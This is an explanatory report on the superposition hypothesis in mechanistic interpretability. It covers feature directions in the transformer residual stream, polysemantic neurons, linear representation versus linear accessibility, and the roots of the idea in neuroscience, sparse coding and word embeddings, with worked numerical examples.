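# The superposition hypothesis: many one-dimensional features stored as directions in the residual stream

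## Features, directions and the residual stream

The superposition hypothesis is about how neural networks, especially language models, hold information while they process an input. According to the hypothesis, a model's internal state is a sum of a few active features, such as "this text is in French", and each feature has its own direction in a high-dimensional space. The model may have more features in total than the space has dimensions. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to work out what a trained network computes, and how, from the numbers inside it. Its vocabulary comes partly from linear algebra and partly from neuroscience, and some terms (feature, dimension, neuron) are easy to misread.

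### The hidden state as a running sum

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The models discussed here are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, or list of d numbers, called the hidden state. We can picture this vector as an arrow from the origin of a d-dimensional space. We can only visualize two or three dimensions, but the algebra is the same for thousands.

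The vector starts out as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that the model looks up for the token. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and contains a large number of simple units called neurons. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that after L layers

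hidden state = embedding + attention output 1 + MLP output 1 + … + attention output L + MLP output L.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel that all the layers use and that does no processing itself. Whatever layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 30, unless a layer in between subtracts it. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information this way, by writing the negative of what they read.

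"Reading" and "writing" are shorthand for matrix multiplication. To read, a layer rescales the stream vector in a normalisation step, then multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights. To write, it multiplies its own results by another matrix and adds the product to the stream. The stream's width d runs from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

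### A feature and its value

A feature is a property of the input that a model may track. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that takes a text and returns a number. Its examples include whether the text is a question, whether it is about dogs and whether a number should come next. The function's value depends only on the text, so whether a given model tracks it is a separate, empirical question.

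A feature is a function, which is distinct from the value it takes at a particular token. In an English letter that quotes one sentence of French, the feature "the current passage is in French" is the same function at every token, but its value is 1 inside the quotation and 0 elsewhere. Many features can have non-zero values at the same position. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", from which a good representation should let one recover that the text is about tennis, names Djokovic, names Nadal, concerns a championship match, describes an event in England and reports a decisive win.

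Defining a feature as "any function of the input" is too broad. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that gave the hypothesis its standard form, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that "cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two, though all three are functions of the input. They consider limiting features to properties that people can understand, but object that a protein-folding network might well rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They settle loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they call this definition slightly circular and don't insist on it. The broad definition is enough for the algebra that follows, but counting the features in a real model requires a decision about what qualifies as one.

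Some features are binary, meaning the property is either present (1) or absent (0). Others are graded, with values that run over a range. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists the truth of an assertion and the latitude of a place among the quantities that earlier researchers had found in language models. The first is binary and the second is graded, but both are one-dimensional. The paper defines a feature's dimension as the number of numbers in its value, which doesn't depend on the width of the model. A function that sends the token "7" to the number 7 is one-dimensional whether the hidden state has 3 entries or 12,000. A function whose value is a pair of numbers, such as a position on a map, would seem to be two-dimensional, although latitude and longitude may be separable into two one-dimensional features.

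### Adding a direction and reading it back

The superposition hypothesis assumes that each feature has a feature direction, a fixed vector of d numbers, and that the model stores the feature's value by multiplying this vector by the value and adding the result to the hidden state.

A space of three dimensions is enough for an example. Let the binary feature "French" have the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let a graded feature "politeness", with values from 0 to 1, have the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). Suppose the text is moderately polite, with value 0.5, and some other part of the model has put 0.7 in the third coordinate. The hidden state is then

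0.5 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) + (0, 0, 0.7) = (0.4, −0.3, 0.7).

An MLP layer then detects that the passage is French and adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the hidden state becomes (1.0, 0.5, 0.7). Neither feature's value appears as a separate coordinate, because the first two coordinates each mix contributions from both features.

A later layer can get the values back with a dot product: multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For French this gives

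(1.0 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1,

and for politeness 0.8 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.5. Before the layer added the French direction, the French reading was 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, as it should have been. The readings come out exactly right for two reasons. Each direction has length 1, so its dot product with itself is 1; and the two directions are perpendicular, so their dot product with each other is 0, and neither feature leaks into the other's reading.

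If the French direction were twice as long, (1.2, 1.6, 0), its dot product with itself would be 4, and a layer would have to read with the shorter vector (0.3, 0.4, 0) to get the value 1. The vector that writes a feature is therefore distinct from the vector that reads it, even when they point the same way. Garg and colleagues call them the representation vector and the probe vector; this report calls them the feature direction and the readout direction.

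An MLP neuron first takes the dot product of the residual stream with its incoming weights. It then adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron with incoming weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) therefore picks up "French" in a single step. The feature itself need not be simple, since recognising French from raw tokens may take several layers of non-linear computation. Elhage and colleagues stress in the toy-models paper that only the step from feature values to the hidden state is linear.

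### Directions, half-lines and lines

A direction differs from a one-dimensional subspace, which also includes the opposite direction, but people in the field often say that a feature "is" one or the other as though they were the same. A binary feature uses only two points along its direction, one for when the feature is absent and one for when it is present.

The multiples of a feature direction w form a line through the origin, which is a one-dimensional subspace. The multiples by zero or a positive number form a half-line, or ray. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) points out that a one-dimensional subspace contains two rays, pointing opposite ways. A graded feature with values of zero and up uses one ray. Latitude, with north positive and south negative, uses the whole line. A feature that is only ever 0 or 1 uses two points, the origin and w. The line is the smallest subspace that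 contains both points, but the binary feature gives no meaning to the other points on it, such as half of w, three times w or minus w.

The choice of which point represents "absent" is partly a convention. If "French" adds a vector w, the same two states can be described as a constant w, plus −w when the feature "not French" is active. Zero can also be ambiguous in a graded feature. A latitude feature adds nothing for a place on the equator, where the latitude is 0, and it also adds nothing for a text that mentions no place. A model that has to distinguish these cases needs another feature, such as "mentions a place".

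The number of features also depends on whether their values can be negative. Peng and colleagues require values of zero or more, a common choice in this literature. Under that rule, two features can share a line, one along u and the other along −u. Elhage and colleagues call this an antipodal pair, and their small trained networks often settle into this arrangement. If both features are active at equal strength, they cancel, and the state looks as if neither were present. This is not a problem for features that never occur together. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies that case on synthetic data. A method that allows only non-negative values needs two directions to describe the pair, while one that allows signed values needs one direction and uses the sign to tell the features apart. Claims about how many features fit into d dimensions can therefore differ by a factor of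 two, depending on whether negative values are allowed.

### Polysemantic neurons

So far the coordinates of the hidden state have had no meaning of their own. Much early interpretability work hoped that each neuron would represent one property, at least inside MLP layers and their counterparts in image models. Some neurons do, but many don't. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these had something in common, they looked at images generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. They found whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared shape.

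A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is polysemantic. Such neurons make a network hard to analyze because the possible relations between their meanings multiply. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. The problem persists in newer models, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity as widespread among the neurons of large language models.

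It is tempting to conclude that a polysemantic neuron must be the result of crowding, with too many features squeezed into too few neurons. Crowding would produce such neurons, but so does something much more innocent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, show this with two features and two neurons. At first feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0, 1), so each neuron carries one feature. Then turn both directions by 45 degrees. A now lies along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71), and for binary features the two neurons take these values:

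| Active features | Neurons before the turn | Neurons after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| A and B | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet the two feature directions are still perpendicular, because their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Taking the dot product with each direction therefore recovers each feature's value exactly, including in the last row. This makes polysemantic neurons alone weak evidence for superposition. Overlap between the feature directions would be better evidence, since rotation doesn't change it.

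### Why the residual stream has no obvious axes

Rotation can matter once a non-linear function is applied. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect inside an MLP depends on where the axes are. Applying a ReLU to the table above leaves the left-hand arrangement unchanged, since it contains no negative numbers. In the rotated arrangement, "B only" changes from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), and the dot products are now 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, although A is absent and B fully present. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture singles out the coordinate axes and makes features more likely to align with them, though it does not guarantee that they will. They mostly reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a layer.

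The residual stream has no such function acting on it. Layers read from it and write to it through full matrices, which can absorb any rotation. Suppose R is a rotation of the d-dimensional space, and we replace every hidden state h with Rh. If we also multiply every writing matrix by R on the left and every reading matrix by R⁻¹ on the right, each layer receives the same numbers as before and the model makes the same predictions, even though the stream's coordinates have changed.

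Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested whether a small transformer depends on the choice of axes in its residual stream. Standard layer normalisation depends slightly on that choice, so they first replaced it with a version that does not, and the model performed as well as before. They then applied a random rotation to the trained model. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation and barely changed after it. It varied far more between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. They also trained models in which each layer used its own randomly chosen set of axes, and these learned essentially as well as ordinary models.

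A transformer can therefore work without special axes in its residual stream, though training leaves some traces of them. For example, *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) links a few last-layer coordinates with unusually large values to the prediction of common words. For the most part, there is no more reason to ask what the 417th coordinate means than to ask what a random direction means. But rotation does not change the lengths of the feature directions or the angles between them, and we can use those angles to say whether features share space.

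## What the hypothesis claims

Engels and colleagues condense the hypothesis into a single equation, which they paraphrase from the toy-models paper and call the One-Dimensional Superposition Hypothesis. For a text t, the hidden state at a given layer and token position is

x(t) = f₁(t) v₁ + f₂(t) v₂ + … + fₘ(t) vₘ,

where each fᵢ is a one-dimensional feature and vᵢ is its direction. A feature is active on some set of texts, and its value counts as zero on all others. Three conditions go with the equation. The features are sparse, there are far more than d of them, and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Two directions of length 1 are nearly perpendicular if their dot product lies between −δ and δ, for some small number δ. With δ = 0.1, the angle between them has to be between 84 and 96 degrees.

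Without such conditions, the equation is trivial. It holds for every network if fᵢ is the i-th coordinate of the hidden state and vᵢ is the i-th axis. It also holds on a dataset if each text has its own feature, active on that text alone, with the text's hidden state as its direction. The sum then has only one term, so it is as sparse as possible, but we learn nothing from it. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, credits the researcher Leo Gao with the similar point that a large enough sparse autoencoder, a network trained to find feature directions, could simply memorise its data. Whether the equation is informative therefore depends on what we accept as a feature. Elhage and colleagues ask that a feature's meaning not depend on the values of the other features, a property they call decomposability.

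### Six claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis claims that each feature is one-dimensional, feature contributions add, features outnumber dimensions, few features are active at once, feature directions are nearly perpendicular, and later layers read features along directions. The last claim is not in the equation, but Elhage and colleagues give it as one of their main reasons for expecting the others. Evidence against one claim often doesn't refute the others.

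The claim that features are one-dimensional would be false if a model represented a property that takes two or more numbers to describe and can't be split into one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues split latitude and longitude into two features because they can vary independently, and they split "breed of dog" into one feature per breed because no two breeds are active together. A property is irreducibly multi-dimensional if neither kind of split works, however the axes are rotated. They argue that the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models, are such a case, and they propose a version of the hypothesis that allows features of several dimensions.

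Additivity means that a feature contributes the same vector whatever else is going on. If "French" adds w to a rude text, it must add w to a polite one. For two binary features A and B,

state with both − state with B only = state with A only − state with neither,

so the four states form a parallelogram. A contribution from A that changed when B was present would break it. Scaling gives another test, since multiplying the whole hidden state by a constant should strengthen every feature in proportion and leave the mixture as it was. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, cites an experiment by the company Conjecture in which scaling one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 changed a label from "cougar" to "fire screen". That is hard to square with the simplest additive picture, though a later layer with fixed thresholds could produce something similar.

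A failure of additivity counts against the hypothesis only if we fix the list of features beforehand. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what we take the features to be, and that we can redescribe apparently non-linear examples using more exotic features. Smith's example of coloured shapes shows how easy this can be. With three colours and three shapes, an additive model needs six directions, but nine directions, one for each combination, will fit any nine hidden states, additive or not.

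The claim that features outnumber dimensions is about what the model represents, not how many concepts exist in the world. In Chan's hypothetical example, the world has 10 million features, but a model 10,000 dimensions wide represents only ten of them. A list of d or fewer features that accounted for everything in the d-dimensional hidden state would refute the claim, but nobody has a complete list for a large language model, so the arguments on both sides are indirect. Elhage and colleagues say there is superposition if the m-by-m matrix of dot products between the m feature directions has no inverse. The matrix never has an inverse when m is greater than d, and the lack of an inverse means that at least two different combinations of feature values produce the same hidden state.

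Sparsity makes this interference tolerable because the combinations of features that collide may hardly ever occur. If a large share of the m features were active at a typical token, the claim would be false and the readings would be full of interference. Sparsity depends on how we describe the features. In a mostly English collection of texts, a "French" feature is rarely active and a "not French" feature is usually active, though they carry the same information. So the claim has to be that some natural list of features exists, few of which are active at a typical token. Chan notes that this already restricts what a feature can be.

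Of the six claims, near-perpendicularity seems the most vulnerable to counterevidence. The statement gives no value for δ, so one overlapping pair proves little, but widespread, systematic overlap would be a serious problem for the claim. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of which words occur in a passage. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" ended up overlapping, so a passage containing "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". This often makes the reading more accurate, because the two words tend to occur together. Training does not favor keeping directions apart when their overlap helps in this way.

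Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, uses the same kind of observation to test the hypothesis as a whole. Suppose we build a substitute hidden space knowing only a model's features and when each is active. According to the hypothesis, any nearly perpendicular arrangement of the feature directions should work, perhaps with some allowance for correlated features. Mendel argues that the substitute would be less usable than the original because the original arrangement carries information. For example, the days of the week lie in order on a circle. If so, a list of features leaves out part of what the model uses, though the features could still exist and add together.

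The claim about reading can fail in two ways. The value might be recoverable only by a non-linear decoder, or a dot product might recover a value that the model never uses. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, placing accurate reading of a value well below evidence that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include both reading and influence in their statement of linear representation: a dot product with the feature's direction measures the feature's strength, and adding a multiple of the direction influences what the model does.

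### Writing a feature and reading it

Garg and colleagues point out that the phrase "linear representation" had been covering two different claims. They keep the name linear representation for the equation above. The other claim, linear accessibility, is about getting the values out. It requires a readout direction rᵢ for every feature, whose dot product with the hidden state comes within a small error of the feature's value on every text in some specified set. Applied to the sum, the readout gives

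rᵢ · x = fᵢ (rᵢ · vᵢ) + the sum, over all other features j, of fⱼ (rᵢ · vⱼ).

The reading is accurate if rᵢ · vᵢ is close to 1 and the other terms add up to nearly zero. The formula does not contain vᵢ · vⱼ, the dot product between two feature directions.

Their example has a "cat" feature with direction (0.5, 0.87) and a "happy" feature with direction (1, 0), 60 degrees apart. If we read "cat" with its own feature direction, a happy text without a cat gives 0.5 instead of 0. We can avoid this by reading "cat" with (0, 1.15), which is perpendicular to the happy direction, and "happy" with (1, −0.58), which is perpendicular to the cat direction. A text about a happy cat has the hidden state (1.5, 0.87), and both readings are 1, up to rounding.

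Garg and colleagues give an extreme example of features that can be read even though their directions are far from perpendicular. They start with vectors c₁, c₂, …, a and b, all of length 1 and nearly perpendicular to one another. Feature i has the direction cᵢ + 3a and the readout cᵢ + 3b. The feature directions all point mostly along a, about 26 degrees from one another, and each is about 84 degrees from its own readout. The features can still be read because a and b are nearly perpendicular, so the large shared parts 3a and 3b add little to each reading. However, the leaks between features can be up to 16 times as large as with the cᵢ alone, so the cᵢ have to be closer to perpendicular at the start. The construction also depends on long vectors. If all feature and readout vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small, each readout must nearly coincide with its feature direction,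 and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

Earlier authors treated the two claims as one. Garg and colleagues quote the toy-models paper, where Elhage and colleagues write that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can pick out the feature in one step. This is correct for perpendicular directions, and also for tilted ones like "cat" and "happy", as long as no feature direction is a combination of the others. At most d features can meet that condition. With more than d features, exact readouts for all of them cannot exist, because the table of products rᵢ · vⱼ has m rows and m columns but a rank of at most d, so it can't have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Approximate readouts may still exist, though Garg and colleagues prove that they require more dimensions than unrestricted decoding does.

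Research practice made it easy to miss the difference between linear representation and linear accessibility. Steering a model by adding a vector relies on linear representation, training a linear probe (a readout fitted to labelled examples) relies on linear accessibility, and sparse autoencoders rely on both. But a probe can succeed even when the hidden state is not a sum of feature vectors. For example, if f₁ and f₂ are binary features and the hidden state is (f₁, f₁ × f₂), the first coordinate gives f₁ perfectly, yet the effect of f₂ depends on whether f₁ is present. Garg and colleagues leave open the question of when features are linearly accessible without being linearly represented.

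### Overlap and recovery

Counting more features than dimensions doesn't show whether the features can still be used. Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. The first, overlap, requires every feature direction in the set to have a non-zero dot product with at least one other. The second, recoverability, requires that a single decoder, which may be any function of the hidden state, can reproduce the values of all the features to a chosen accuracy. They measure accuracy with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0.

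The overlap condition excludes features that only look entangled, such as a perpendicular pair rotated away from the neuron axes. The recoverability condition excludes features that overlap too much for their values to be recovered. If two unrelated binary features both add the same vector, a hidden state containing that vector once could come from either, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases. We could add any number of directions if their values didn't have to be recoverable. Shi and colleagues similarly note that having more than d directions guarantees only that some pair is not perpendicular, not that the values can be recovered.

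Shi and colleagues also give a small example that satisfies both conditions. The hidden space has one dimension. Feature A adds 1, feature B subtracts 1, and each is active independently with probability p. A decoder that treats positive numbers as A and negative numbers as B is wrong only when both features are active and cancel. Its R² for each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 when p is 1%. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 however rare the features are, because half of the variance in the hidden state comes from the other feature. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, and use "linear superposition" for cases where a linear decoder is good enough. A linear probe may therefore score poorly even when the feature is present and recoverable by a non-linear decoder.

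This definition isn't quite equivalent to the others. It averages errors over the data, so it allows a rare failure like the cancellation of A and B, whereas Garg and colleagues require a small error on every permitted combination. It also allows a set with no more than d members. For example, "cat" and "happy", taken as two members of a larger stock, count as being in superposition because they overlap and are recoverable. By the criterion of Elhage and colleagues, the two on their own do not, because their matrix of dot products is invertible.

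### What linear features and polysemantic neurons leave open

A model can represent d or fewer features linearly without superposition by giving them perpendicular directions. In Chan's model with ten features, an ordinary linear map would recover all ten. When a probe finds the direction for "French", or adding a vector makes a model's answers more polite, that is evidence that these features have directions, but only weak evidence of how many other features there are.

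Polysemantic neurons are no better as proof, common as they are. Chan mentions an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203. But besides crowding and rotation, the computation itself can produce such neurons. Chan trained a network with four neurons to multiply two numbers, x and y. A convenient way to do this uses the identity

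xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²,

so the neurons end up responding to x + y and x − y. A researcher who varied one input at a time would find a neuron that fires when x is large and also when y is large, and might call it polysemantic. Yet there are only two quantities and four neurons, so no crowding forced them to share. One could reply that x + y was the real feature all along, in which case the neuron only looked polysemantic because the researcher had the wrong list.

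Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They also say that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so their success doesn't establish that a model uses superposition. Chan still expects superposition to explain a substantial fraction of polysemantic neurons, and admits having no demonstration of the alternatives in a real model.

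### Some features, or everything the model computes with

Taken literally, the equation covers the entire hidden state. Prieto and colleagues write "approximately equal" instead, and Shi and colleagues add a residual term for whatever the features leave out. The claim depends heavily on how much that term is allowed to contain. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are.

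Smith also separates out an assumption that often accompanies the strong version, that people can understand each direction's meaning in isolation. For example, a model might store a counter for some internal loop along a direction, and nobody could interpret it by looking at which texts activate it. If both the strong version and this assumption hold, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith says this view led to the proposal that researchers could list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous.

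The main argument against the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something tacitly, through how it behaves, without any internal part that stands for it. A chess program may move its knights correctly without a feature for the rule about knights. Smith's other example is AlphaZero, which chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be nowhere inside it to read off the reason. Finding many features with directions doesn't answer this argument, because the argument concerns knowledge that looking for directions would miss.

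A commenter on Smith's essay doubted that researchers could use any existing method to tell whether the strong version of the hypothesis is false, or true but with features people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure that clearly played a role in the model's computation but did not fit the description in terms of directions would be strong counter-evidence, and gave the circular features of Engels and colleagues as an example. Defenders could complicate the hypothesis to accommodate such a structure, or define "feature" more vaguely, which Smith regards as a common move. The commenter also reported that many concepts had responded poorly to steering in their own experiments, and took this as weak evidence against the strong version. The evidence is weak because a failed intervention may mean only that the researchers had found the wrong direction.

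Another reader asked whether a transformer's MLP layers were already a counterexample, since they are non-linear and do something. Smith answered that the toy-models paper had suggested a way to explain MLPs as approximate operations on feature directions, with everything else behaving like noise, and agreed that people should have been more suspicious of this. The reader replied that the hypothesis doesn't limit how non-linear the operations can be. If most of the interesting computation happens in those operations, a complete list of feature directions would identify the variables but not explain how the model computes with them.

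In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong", at least in the form that includes interpretable meanings. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to ask how the feature understands the concept. Smith finds a version that makes no claim about meaning more defensible, but is still sceptical of it. Barez and colleagues similarly describe linear representation in their survey as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

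Some readers also objected to the essay calling the weak version well supported. Smith explained that the evidence supported something like "you can often find examples" of a network using a direction, and conceded that going from there to the weak version as written was a bit of a leap.

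## How the hypothesis grew out of earlier work

Most parts of the superposition hypothesis are older than the transformer. They come from neuroscience, image processing and the study of word vectors, and for a long time nobody had a reason to combine them.

### Local and distributed codes

Neuroscientists have long asked how a group of neurons can represent many different stimuli. In a local code, each stimulus has its own neuron, while in a distributed code, each stimulus corresponds to a pattern across several neurons. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the term "distributed code" covers two different ideas, and separates them using an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. The example has sixteen stimuli, four shapes in each of four colours, and each neuron is either on or off.

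A local code needs sixteen neurons. It can represent a red circle and a blue square together by activating the neuron for each, and a neuron in the next layer can respond to any set of stimuli.

Another code uses eight neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes. A red circle switches on "red" and "circle". Olah calls this composition, meaning that the code builds each representation from reusable parts. It saves neurons, but a red circle next to a blue square now switches on the same neurons as a red square next to a blue circle. A single linear readout can also no longer pick out some sets of stimuli. For example, no choice of weights lets a neuron fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The weights for black plus circle and for white plus triangle would both have to exceed the neuron's threshold, while those for black plus triangle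 and for white plus circle would both have to stay at or below it. This is impossible because both pairs of sums add up to the same total.

Four neurons can represent 16 coloured shapes if each shape gets its own on-off pattern, since there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Olah calls this maximal superposition. It works only when one stimulus appears at a time. If the shapes coded 1010 and 0101 appear together and the neurons respond to both, the result is 1111, which already stands for another coloured shape. And if we assign the patterns arbitrarily, there is usually no linear readout for "red".

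Composition and superposition therefore compete for the same space. A group of d on-off neurons has 2ᵈ possible states. Features that can occur in any combination need a separate state for every combination, so at most d of them fit. If only one feature occurs at a time, up to 2ᵈ fit, though retrieving them takes a non-linear step. Sparse features fall in between, because combinations of many features rarely occur, which leaves states free for other features. Thorpe also describes a mixed code, in which the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. Green might switch on neurons A and B, while square switches on D and E. Each neuron is polysemantic, but the directions for green and square can still be added together.

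Elhage and colleagues' argument centers on how often features occur together, which they say sets their work apart from the neuroscience they had read. Neurons that encode the fineness of a visual pattern have to respond to white noise, which contains every degree of fineness at once. But an arm can reach for only one of several distant targets at a time, so the neurons that encode the target could share dimensions heavily.

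### Sparse coding

The additive equation has a precedent in work on vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, start from the assumption that an image is a weighted sum of basis functions,

image = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₘφₘ.

Each φᵢ is a small picture that stays the same for all images, while the coefficients aᵢ change from one image to the next. The set of φᵢ is now usually called a dictionary. They conjectured that a natural image can be represented with only a few members of a large dictionary.

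The dictionary may be overcomplete, which *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) defines as having more elements than the input has effective dimensions. An image then has many possible descriptions, and the method needs a rule for choosing one. For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the dictionary has three elements, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The image (1, 1) is the sum of the first two elements, and also 1.41 times the third. The 1996 method minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients. If the penalty is the sum of their absolute values, it is 2 for the first description and 1.41 for the second, so the method selects the description with a single element.

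For each image, the algorithm finds the coefficients that minimize the objective function, then adjusts the dictionary slightly to reduce it further. Olshausen and Field trained it on 16-by-16-pixel patches of landscape photographs. Most of the dictionary elements became small, oriented, edge-like patterns, similar to those that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. They also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from overlapping components, and it recovered the components. The second result is more relevant to superposition because it shows that an algorithm can learn non-perpendicular directions from unlabeled data.

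The main experiment used 192 dictionary elements for patches of 256 pixels, so by pixel count there were fewer features than dimensions. Sparse coding also gives each element its own unit, whose activity is the coefficient, whereas the superposition hypothesis is about a network that has no such units and holds only the weighted sum. The pixels correspond to the network's hidden state, and the units correspond to the feature values that a researcher would like to recover.

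### Arithmetic with word vectors

Word embeddings provided evidence that trained networks arrange their own representations additively. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, which trains a simple network to predict either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. The network learns one vector for each word, whatever the context.

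To answer the question "what is to small as biggest is to big?", they computed

vector(biggest) − vector(big) + vector(small)

and looked for the word whose vector had the smallest angle to the result. The best-known example, from earlier work that they cite, is king − man + woman, which lands near queen. They wrote 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar. With 640-dimensional vectors, the version that predicts neighbours from a word got 55% of the first kind and 59% of the second kind right. An older recurrent network managed 9% and 36%. The scoring was strict, since a synonym of the right answer counted as wrong.

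The test was also lenient because the search excluded the words in the question. If man and woman have similar vectors, king − man + woman is still close to king, so queen may rank first only because king is excluded. A correct answer therefore shows that the offset points in roughly the right direction, not that king − man + woman equals queen.

Exact equality would be the parallelogram that additivity requires. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) works through a small theoretical case with two binary attributes, royal or not and male or female. Apart from a common factor, the embeddings are

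man (1, −a, −b), woman (1, −a, b), king (1, a, −b), queen (1, a, b),

where a and b are constants, and king − man + woman gives exactly queen. If we drop the third coordinate, the equation still holds, but only because king and queen now have the same vector. The example has two attributes and three dimensions. Analogies of this sort can support the claim that feature contributions add, but they need no superposition at all.

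Embeddings in current models separate concepts less neatly. *ICA Lens* (2026) splits the token embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B, a small language model, into statistically independent components. King and queen share a component for royalty, and queen has a strong one for "woman, female". But queen also has a component for the letter Q, and king has one for the letter K, so the difference between the two vectors reflects spelling as well as gender.

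### Several senses in one vector

A word with several meanings still gets only one vector in word2vec. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what happens to the meanings. Their example is "tie", which can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They found that its vector is approximately

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, drawn match) + …,

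where each sense vector is the one the word would have if people had marked that sense as a separate word throughout the training text. Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense.

The explanation relies on a simplified model of text in which each passage has a topic vector, and a word is more likely to appear when its own vector points the same way. Arora and colleagues prove that, under this model, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average of the vectors of the words around it. If 60% of the passages containing "tie" are about clothing and 40% are about sport, the average over all of them is 0.6 times the clothing average plus 0.4 times the sport average. A linear transformation preserves such sums, so the vector for "tie" is approximately 0.6 times the vector for the clothing sense plus 0.4 times the vector for the sport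 sense.

They tested this by inventing ambiguous words. They chose pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single new word throughout the text, and trained a vector for the new word. With ten pairs and the embedding method GloVe, the cosine similarity between the predicted and trained vectors averaged 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was 0.77. Two random vectors in a 300-dimensional space would have a cosine similarity close to 0. However, the error with ten pairs was 29% by their measure, so the sum is only an approximation.

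We cannot recover the senses from the equation alone, because a vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore applied sparse coding to all the word vectors at once. They looked for about 2,000 directions, which they call discourse atoms, such that each word's vector combines at most five of them. Words have to share atoms because there are far fewer atoms than words. For example, the clothing sense of "tie" uses the same atom as "trousers" and "waistcoat". The other atoms for "tie" were close to words about sports seasons, goalless scorelines, electrical wiring and opera singers. Arora and colleagues warn that the last one or two atoms for a word are often mistakes. The number 2,000 was not entirely arbitrary, since runs from different random starting points found largely the same atoms.

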